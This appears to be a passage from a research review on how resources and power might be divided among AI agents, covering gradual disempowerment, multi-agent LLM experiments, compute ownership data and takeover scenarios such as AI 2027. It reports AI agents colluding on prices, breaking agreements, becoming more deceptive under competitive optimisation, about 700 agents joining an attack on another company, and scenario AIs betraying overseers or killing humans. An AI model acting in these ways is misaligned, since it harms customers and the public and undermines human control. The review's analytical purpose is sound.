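Governments may change in a similar way. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate people and extend political rights. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and the same could happen to states funded mainly by taxes from AI companies. An automated army might obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers can refuse. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted and interpreted laws that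 neither voters nor politicians understood.

Culture has also depended on people to spread it. A belief that destroyed the communities that held it usually disappeared with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such a belief. Human culture might also flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have used modern technology to create and share more elaborate traditional art but remain marginal in the states around them.

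The three changes may reinforce one another, and a remedy for one can make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. All of this could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event.

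Legal ownership may therefore overstate a holder's effective share of resources. Suppose humans own 90 percent of all capital, but the AI systems that manage it follow the owners' wishes for only a third of it and reinvest the rest under rules that nobody can change in practice. The owners' effective share is then 30 percent. If no person or AI wants what the reinvestment eventually produces, the other 60 points count toward no value bloc's share, and the blocs' shares add up to less than 100 percent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest looking for this gap by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision.

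### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that some will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever is left. An honest AI could also invest every owner's money equally well. Because few people own much capital, the essay expects power to become highly concentrated among humans. It considers the disempowerment of all humans after technical alignment is solved about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

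This argument relies partly on how few people run the leading states and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, these people would see their own disempowerment coming, and a few dozen people should be able to agree to prevent it. Kulveit replied that an institution's AI systems would probably serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer sets the taxes or decides how to spend them.

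A critic of this example noted that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and some later monarchs gave way because they feared the same fate. If leaders also resisted losing power to AI, the process would look more like a conventional takeover.

Other replies concerned how secure capital income would be. Someone whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If wages disappeared, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and a failure of property rights would do far more damage than it would today, even if it were no more likely. The objections make it seem less likely that everyone will lose influence, but they give little reason to think that people who own almost nothing would be protected.

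*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a version of the threat that its author finds more convincing. In this scenario, about 20 leading companies sell AI systems that don't seek power but are slightly misaligned. People who use them freely get ahead of people who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify this, such as the idea that AI systems are entitled to some resources for their own projects. Each user gains relative to other humans while humanity's total share falls. The author doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for so long, since millions of AI systems could be working on the problem.

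Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People respond to what they expect. For example, depositors who fear that a bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could likewise lead to mass opposition or violent conflict long before machines had replaced most workers. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that automated policing and AI-made culture could defeat it. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people organise while states and companies still need them.

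### Failures that need more than one agent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they want the same result but fail to achieve it, as when two cars meet on a narrow road and swerve to the same side. In a conflict, their goals differ and they fail to reach an agreement that would be better for all. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, for example when pricing programs act together to keep prices high. None of these failures can occur in a world with only one agent, although a dominant AI might run many copies of itself that failed in similar ways.

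The report also identifies seven risk factors. A model with one AI and one set of principals can represent parts of some of them.

| Risk factor | Example with many agents | What a single-agent model can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Rivals bluff about their strength | An AI hides information from its principals |
| Network effects | A fault spreads from one agent to those connected to it | Nothing comparable |
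| Selection pressures | Ruthless agents win customers from scrupulous ones | Training favours some traits within one AI |
| Destabilising dynamics | Automated weapons respond to one another's false alarms | Feedback between one AI and its surroundings |
| Commitment and trust | Rivals can't make credible promises to disarm | Promises between an AI and its principals |
| Emergent agency | A group pursues a goal that none of its members has | Nothing comparable |
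| Multi-agent security | An attacker divides a forbidden task among agents that each see a harmless part | An attack on one AI |

Counting a value bloc's resources can hide some of these problems too, because its members may waste much of what they own by miscoordinating. It can also hide collusion. If three companies with different values each hold 20 percent of all resources, and their AI systems secretly work together, the companies' shares on paper stay the same while the AIs jointly control a majority.

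## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test some of these arguments on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. An LLM becomes an agent when software describes a situation to it, prompts it to choose an action, and carries out that action. A researcher can put several such agents in a simulated fishery or market, change one rule, and run the simulation again. Most experiments measure how well the group does as a whole, and only a few measure how much each agent ends up with, which is the information required for a forecast based on shares.

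### Sharing a common pool

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what the others caught and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain. In a second version, the agents share a pasture, and in a third, their factories pollute a shared river.

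The experiments covered fifteen models, with five runs of each version per model. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, while more than half of the models never did. Communication reduced overuse by 21 percent. Groups also lasted longer when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. When a newcomer that sought only its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the number of successful runs fell from 8 to 5 and the catch was divided much less equally. All of these models are now old, and the agents in each group were copies of a single model.

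*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one agent more power than the rest. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. In the equal version, each can take up to $30 a round. The remainder then doubles, to at most $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. Taking a dollar earns an agent 33 cents, while leaving it in the pool earns all four agents 25 cents each. In the other versions, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "boss" still has the $30 limit, but a "king" can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool and may lie about it.

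The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs for each entry.

| Model | Four equals | One boss | One king | One king who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wealth can be a poor measure of power when the rules let one agent do things the others cannot. The king is one of four agents and starts with no more money than the others, so it would have a quarter of the influence if influence depended on headcount or starting wealth. But across the eleven models Borah tested, the more of the remaining pool the dominant agent took each round, the sooner the pool collapsed, with a correlation of −0.86. Ignorance doesn't explain the collapses, since GPT-4o-mini's pools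 lasted only one round under a king even though it answered every question correctly on a separate test of how much it could take sustainably.

GPT-4o preserved the shared pool in every run of Borah's game among equal agents, but preserved the resource in only about half of its GovSim runs. The rules probably explain much of the difference, because Borah's game rewards agents for what they leave and limits what each can take. Borah's agents also can't talk, punish one another or form coalitions, as people who share a fishery usually can.

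*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) adds some of these institutions to GovSim. Five agents write and vote on laws for their fishery, and can fine members, transfer resources or expel someone. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the proportion of runs in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. It gave no such advantage when the fishery could not support everyone. In those runs, agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but the group rejected these laws.

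Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make agents more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common fund, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each agent earns more by keeping its tokens. Agents can also join an institution whose members reward and punish one another. Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in a similar experiment. Models trained to reason at length before answering contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. One of these, o1-mini, earned 39.8 tokens a round, while GPT-4o earned 48.1.

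These reasoning models date from 2024 and early 2025. The later reasoning model o3 preserved the pool in all of Borah's runs among equals, so the pattern may not hold for newer models or other games.

### From one agent to a group

A model that behaves well in a small group may behave badly in a large one. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for several games and turn them into computer code. They told the models to put the group first in half of the instructions and to be selfish in the other half. The programs then played 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256.

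In one game, each player harvests lightly or heavily from a common pool. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies did well whatever the mix of instructions. In groups of 64, they achieved only about half the possible welfare, even when every player had instructions to put the group first. Testing Gemini only in small groups would have given little warning of this drop.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instructions of anyone who earned more. This copying process resembles the share-growth equation, except that it tracks the number of users choosing each type of agent, not wealth. With groups of four, welfare in the common pool settled at 91 percent of the way from the worst possible result to the best. With groups of 64, it settled at 15 percent, and 81 percent of users had chosen selfish agents. In the public goods game, the same change in group size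 reduced welfare from 65 to 4 percent.

The likely reason is that small groups sometimes contain only cooperators, who then earn more than other groups and attract imitators. If half of all users have cooperative agents, a random group of four contains only cooperators about 6 percent of the time, but this almost never happens in a group of 64. The simulation omits communication, reputation and punishment, all of which might help large groups cooperate. It shows where imitation would lead under these conditions but doesn't estimate how quickly real users would get there.

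Groups can also adopt a preference that none of their members had at first, or reverse one that they had. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), groups of 24 agents had to settle on one of two words, and sometimes agreed on the one that agents had initially disfavoured. A group's behaviour is also an unreliable guide to how its members behave. According to *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), LLM agents on a network can match the overall level of cooperation among people even though individual agents do not respond to their neighbours as people do.

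### Prices and markets

Cooperation among sellers may harm everyone else. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), LLM agents set prices in markets with few sellers. They quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Apparently harmless phrases in their instructions changed how high the prices went, partly because of concern about starting a price war. The agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) chose quantities of several products instead of prices, and divided the market between them. Two equal firms that collude in either way can remain equal while both gain at their customers' expense.

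Copies of the same model may collude unusually easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of equally patient agents raised prices by 22 percent when both used DeepSeek-R1, and by 57 percent with another model. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one weakened the collusion. But a difference in model size sometimes strengthened it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Experiments with identical sellers may therefore overstate collusion in markets with varied sellers, although variety does not always prevent it.

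In a real market, buyers also have to find sellers and decide whom to believe. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation that includes these steps. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking, question several restaurants' agents, negotiate and pay. Researchers can use the simulation to study how agents affect both buyers and sellers, which experiments on pricing alone leave out.

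The longest contests between different models come from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. In the single-player version, described on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and coping with disruptions. In the Arena version, several agents have machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

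TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported the results of an Arena contest in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $7,000, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with $3,200. If they all started with the $500 that agents receive in the single-player version, their shares of the combined money went from a third each to 42, 40 and 18 percent. Opus 5 led the single-player ranking, with an average of $11,182 over five runs, but came second here. The top two finished close together in a single contest, so another contest could easily have reversed their order.

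Part of Sol's success came from breaking an agreement. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), the agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent profit on each bottle to become the cheapest seller.

Willingness to collude varies even among models from one developer. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an Arena contest in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, which would have let it control the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier models and performed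 worse. This fits the idea that scruples are a disadvantage in competition, but the models differ in many other ways that could explain the results.

### Stronger and weaker negotiators

If more capable agents get better deals, agents with equal resources will not stay equal for long. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether more capable agents do get better deals. For one week, 69 employees had AI agents buy and sell real possessions for them, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, with a budget of $100 each. The employees could not intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran four markets in parallel. In two of them, everyone had the powerful model Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

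Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. In the market where people actually carried out the deals, the agents made 186 deals, or between five and six per person, counting purchases and sales. At that rate, the price advantage alone would be about $14 a week on a budget of $100.

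People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, and of the 28 who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively made no statistically significant difference. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues at the company that made both models, so the size of the gap may be different in other markets.

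The 2025 paper *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes giving agents equal budgets in auctions, so that richer users do not automatically get more of a scarce resource. Project Deal suggests that equal budgets would not be enough, because everyone there had $100 but people with better agents could buy more with it.

Other negotiation experiments measure how agents divide the surplus, which is the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates deals in a supply chain, GPT-5.2 got about 65 percent of the surplus when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and 52 percent when buying from it. The larger model gained by holding out longer. When the models came from different companies, the more capable one did not reliably get more.

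An agent's role also matters. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), o3 was among the best buyers but got only 44 to 50 percent of the surplus on average, depending on the price range. Results for small models are inconsistent. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano often captured the whole surplus as a seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even from a strong position. Fluent persuasion may matter less than expected. When *TERMS-Bench* (2026) removed the other side's natural-language messages, three models kept the same ranking and the two stronger ones got slightly better prices.

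An agent can also lose its user's money without facing a better negotiator. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers' agents sometimes exceeded their budgets or offered more than the retail price, and that sellers' agents sometimes accepted less than the goods had cost.

Unlike a higher growth rate, a lasting bargaining advantage would not eventually give the stronger agent almost all the wealth. GPT-5.2 got an average of about 59 percent of the surplus across its results as a buyer and as a seller. Suppose it starts with 10 percent of the wealth in a two-agent economy, where all growth comes from trade between the two and adds 10 percent to their total wealth each year. If it always gets 59 percent of the gains, its share of the wealth rises to about 40 percent after ten years and eventually approaches 59 percent, whatever share it starts with. In a real economy, agents also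 earn returns on what they already own, which could slow or reverse this change.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition makes LLMs less honest. They optimised the models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. The table shows how success and undesirable behaviour changed.

| Setting | Gain | Change in behaviour |
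|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. A developer that tested the models only before this optimisation would have underestimated how often they later misled people.

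The changes are relative, so their importance depends on how common the behaviour was before. If 1 post in 100 had contained disinformation, an increase of 188.6 percent would mean almost 3 in 100. The audiences were also simulated. Real customers might discover a deception and stop buying, so honesty could be more profitable in the long run.

If two sellers had equal sales and one gained 6.3 percent once, its share would rise only from 50 to 51.5 percent. If it gained another 6.3 percent on its rival every year, it would have 90 percent of the market after about 36 years. El and Zou's results don't show whether the advantage would last that long, or whether the honest seller would start to deceive people too. In that case, the two could return to equal shares in a less honest market, as in Alexander's account of Moloch.

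### Unequal starts and longer runs

A direct test of resource weighting would give agents different starting resources, let them trade, bargain and compete, and record each agent's share over time. None of the experiments above does this, and such tests seem to be rare.

*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gives agents endowments of $20, $50 or $80 in a public goods game. It reports what they contribute, but not how their shares of the total wealth change. On average, agents with $80 contributed less when others had smaller endowments than when everyone had $80, and human players did the same. Contributing to the fund redistributes wealth. Suppose three agents with $20, $50 and $80 contribute everything, and the game multiplies the fund by 1.6. Each receives $80, so their shares are equal. If nobody contributes, the shares stay at 13, 33 and 53 percent.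 A rich agent therefore protects its share by contributing less, even if everyone ends up with less money.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) comes closer to the test. It compares how agents ranked by wealth at the start and end of a simulation of a town's economy. After two weeks, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the order did not change, and 21 percent of agents had moved to a different fifth of the distribution. A random reshuffle would have moved 80 percent. After 12 weeks, the correlation was 0.83 and 45 percent had moved. After 26 weeks, it was 0.75 and 46 percent had moved. Many researchers stop after two weeks, which here would have led them to conclude that the distribution of wealth was fixed.

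The 26-week result comes from a single run, and rankings don't show how much of the total wealth each agent holds. If the richest agent went from 30 to 60 percent of all wealth while every agent kept the same rank, the rank correlation would still be 1. The experiment suggests that starting wealth predicts an agent's rank well for a short time and less well later.

Large differences can also develop from an almost equal start. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates 5,000 researchers who compete for funding. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has almost everything. Over ten simulated years, the coefficient for funding rose from about 0.04 to 0.36, and almost half of the researchers ran out of resources and left. Even so, all 53 research topics still had active researchers at the end.

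The experiments give good reason to doubt that agents with equal resources will have equal influence. An agent can gain a larger share because the rules favour it, because it negotiates better, or because it breaks an agreement that others keep. The experiments provide much less evidence about agents with different values. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses a single model for each GovSim team so that differences in ability do not affect the results, but copies of one model tend to share the same habits and mistakes. The agents compete for fish or money, but usually none of them wants the resources for a purpose that the others reject, so such experiments cannot show how blocs with different values would divide the future. In most of these games, agents also cannot invest their winnings, copy themselves or seize what another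 agent owns.

Short games can also miss the slow changes that matter most for long-run shares. If two agents start equal and one grows 1 percentage point faster per round, its share rises from 50 to 53 percent in a 12-round game. Five runs could easily fail to detect that difference.

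## Observed shares and written scenarios

Computing power, or compute, is the resource that outsiders can count most easily in the real AI industry. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of who owns and uses it, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100, a common Nvidia AI chip. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total.

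### Who owns the chips

Google owns more AI compute than any other company, about 5 million units at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The table also gives Epoch's figures for the next four companies, as reported on longform.social. The figures for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and for the AI developer xAI come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

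| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| All Chinese companies | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | 17% |

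The last row is mostly smaller cloud companies, some of which build data centres with their governments' support in countries such as Canada and France. Nobody has a full breakdown of it.

The squared shares of the seven named companies add up to about 0.126. If thousands of small firms held everything else, the effective number of holders would be 1/0.126, or 7.9. If the Chinese companies acted as one holder and "everyone else" as another, the sum would be 0.156 and the effective number 6.4. Chip ownership is therefore about as concentrated as if six to eight owners held equal shares.

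Ownership is slowly becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners, all American, held 63 percent of the total in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. That is still far from a monopoly, since the largest owner would need two or three partners to reach a majority.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear when compute is counted by owner, because they rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead counts the compute that each of five leading US developers uses, whoever owns it.

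| Developer | Best estimate, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI has less than three times as much as SpaceXAI, and the effective number for these five is 4.5, close to the maximum of 5. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are very uncertain, but this hardly affects the result. If DeepMind were at the top of its interval and the others stayed at their best estimates, the effective number would still be 4.1.

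However, these developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million units were running at the end of 2025 and that OpenAI used between 10 and 15 percent of them. Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models, generates images, or selects the posts and advertisements people see.

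Because this remainder is unknown, it is almost impossible to calculate an effective number for all users. The five developers account for about 38 percent of the 16 million units. If the other 62 percent were spread across very many tiny users, the effective number would be about 31. If a single user had all of it, the number would be 2.4. Neither extreme is realistic, but they show how little we can learn about everyone else from a figure for the five best-known companies.

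Chip owners and users can also be rivals. Anthropic has agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, with about 300,000 units, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, although the two companies compete to build the best models. To estimate how much research Anthropic can do this year, a modeller should count these chips as Anthropic's. Counting by owner would be more informative for modelling a serious conflict, because the owner might be able to switch the chips off.

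The developers' share may soon be much larger. Epoch AI offers a naive illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year and reach about 80 percent within five years. If each then had 40 percent, the effective number of users would be about 3, however the rest was divided. The two companies could not outgrow the world total forever, and spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

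### Two countries, or fewer

The effective number of holders changes again if all the companies in a country count as one holder. From 2022 to June 2026, about 72 percent of new AI computing power went to the United States and just under 10 percent to China, according to Epoch estimates in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. The effective number of countries is then between 1.8 and 1.9, depending on how the remaining 18 percent is divided among other countries.

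The American share has also been rising. It was between 60 and 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. When one country has 78 percent, the effective number cannot be higher than 1.64.

The number falls from about seven owners to fewer than two countries because counting by country treats Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI as one holder. This would be accurate if the US government could direct how these companies use their chips. It has some such power, since it decides which chips they may sell to China. But the companies use much of their compute to compete with one another and do not obviously want the same future, so a country need not be a single value bloc.

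Estimates of China's share differ, mainly because of smuggling. The 5 percent in the table of owners leaves out chips that reached China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million units of compute were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. That would put the total near 2 million units, about 10 percent of the world's. So the American advantage could be from about 7 to 1, using the newsletter's figures, to 16 to 1, the ratio given in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

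Counting sites or chips instead of computing power makes China look stronger. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, which gives Chinese companies about 30 percent of these hubs. China also received 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. Its share of computing power is much lower because many of its chips are older or less powerful. Judging China's strength by these counts is the same mistake as forecasting influence from the number of agents instead of their resources.

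### How long a lead lasts

Compute is only an input to what AI models can do. Epoch compares the models' capabilities by combining dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and the median leading model stayed at the top for about seven weeks.

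In some of these changes, a company's new model overtook one of its own earlier models. Globaia, a site that displays Epoch AI's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one company to another. Epoch AI notes that every record-holder since 2023 has come from the United States.

If a rival usually overtakes the best model within two months, the leading developers are probably only weeks or a few months apart. This is good evidence that none of them has pulled away so far, but weaker evidence about the future, because in the model of self-reinforcing growth described earlier, a lead becomes obvious only near the end. The index also cannot include unreleased models.

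Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This is surprisingly short given how much less compute China has. If a developer's compute grows fourfold every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, a sevenfold disadvantage equals about 1.4 years of growth and a sixteenfold disadvantage equals two years. Chinese developers must therefore be getting more out of each chip, learning from American models, or both. 80,000 Hours argues that they could not keep up without American help.

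The gap is even smaller for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to an estimate published on 1 June in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best of them had been about four months behind the best closed models since January, slightly further behind than in October 2025. Many people can therefore obtain almost the best AI available, but they still need hardware to run it. Someone with a thousand chips can run far fewer copies than a company with a million, so open models distribute capability much more evenly than power.

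### Counting the agents themselves

None of these figures measures how many AI agents act independently, and a simple headcount can be misleading. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had joined a common attack on another company in July. If every agent has equal weight and the 700 are treated as one actor with their combined weight, the effective number of actors is about 2.9 instead of 1,200. The 700 may have cooperated only for this attack, so they did not necessarily form a lasting value bloc. But a modeller who assumed 1,200 independent decisions would have badly underestimated the chance of a large joint action.

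### AI 2027

Companies and governments hold today's shares of resources, so those shares cannot show who would hold power if AI systems began to act for themselves. Some researchers have therefore written detailed scenarios. Writing a scenario forces them to decide who gets what and why, but the result is not evidence that events will happen that way.

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads with about 20 percent of the world's AI compute. China has about 12 percent and concentrates its efforts in a company called DeepCent. China's share in the story is close to current estimates, but OpenBrain's is larger than OpenAI's was at the end of 2025. Real American developers are also closer to one another than those in the story.

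The scenario has two endings. In the first, the United States and China keep racing, and neither country's leading AI shares its makers' goals. The two AIs compromise by designing a common successor, which both governments accept because they believe it will keep the peace. The successor enforces the bargain between the AIs, and in 2030 it kills nearly all humans. Companies and governments get no share of the result, even though they owned all the computers at the start.

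In the second ending, the US government transfers the compute of OpenBrain's American rivals to OpenBrain, which raises its share of compute from 20 to 50 percent. OpenBrain slows down long enough to build an AI that does what its overseers want. The Chinese AI remains misaligned and betrays its own government in return for some of the resources of space. Most of the future's resources go to the American side. People survive and become very rich, but a small committee controls OpenBrain's AI.

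The Chinese government does badly in both endings, and its small share of compute is only part of the reason. In the second ending, a minority share is enough to win something in the negotiations, but the AI that negotiates keeps the gains for itself. A share of resources therefore serves its owner's values only if the AI that controls it is aligned.

### Several AIs, and a division by percentage

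*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* drops the assumption of a single American leader. In this later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, several companies stay close together, as they have in reality, and competition between their AIs leads to a division of space by percentage.

This nearly treats a resource-weighted share as a forecast, but the percentages in an agreement need not match the parties' earlier shares of compute. An AI that could cause great damage might obtain more than its share, and one that badly wanted to avoid a war might accept less. The agreement would also have to hold after the parties spread out. Each would need to keep enough force to punish violations, or all would need to trust a common enforcer.

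In a division of this kind, humans can expect something only if one of the parties cares about them or takes orders from them. Suppose three AIs agree on shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and only the third sets aside a tenth of its share for humans. Humanity would get 2 percent. That might still be millions of galaxies, so people with modest wants could live very well, but people who value resources linearly would have lost almost everything.

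In both scenarios, powerful AIs would rather make a deal than fight to the end. The scenarios come from the same group, so they are not independent judgements. Clifton's reasons why capable agents might fail to agree apply to both.

### Five futures by speed and concentration

*Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers a wider range. Its five scenarios are mostly about companies and governments, and less about what AIs might negotiate among themselves. They differ in speed and concentration, roughly as follows.

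| Scenario | Speed of AI progress | Who holds most of the power | What keeps the division in place | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Slow | Many companies and countries | Ordinary markets and laws | They stay in control |
| Diplomacy | Restrained by agreement | Cooperating governments | An international agreement | They stay in control if the agreement holds |
| Big AI | Fast | A few technology companies | Ownership of models and compute | They depend heavily on those companies |
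| Arms race | Fast | The United States and China | Military deterrence | They face a growing risk of war |
| Take-off | Fastest | The leading AI project, and perhaps its AI | Nothing reliable | They may lose control |

Compute has become more concentrated among a few companies, as in the Big AI scenario, and in the United States and China, as in the arms race scenario. Leads are short and open models lag only slightly, which fits a world with more participants. Progress is currently too fast to fit the plateau scenario, but it could slow if spending on compute stopped growing.

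Fast progress and concentration need not occur together. A single government could dominate a world where progress is slow, and in the models of divergence, fast progress favours a leader only if the leader keeps much of it to itself.

### Forecasts of one pole or many

No published survey seems to ask experts whether one agent or many will hold power after advanced AI arrives. Surveys more often ask when AI will reach a certain level of ability. The closest substitutes are the personal estimates that Bostrom and Critch gave, but Bostrom's is about whether a singleton will ever form, and Critch's are about two kinds of catastrophe this century. Both could be right, since many agents might compete for centuries before one of them won or they all agreed to merge.
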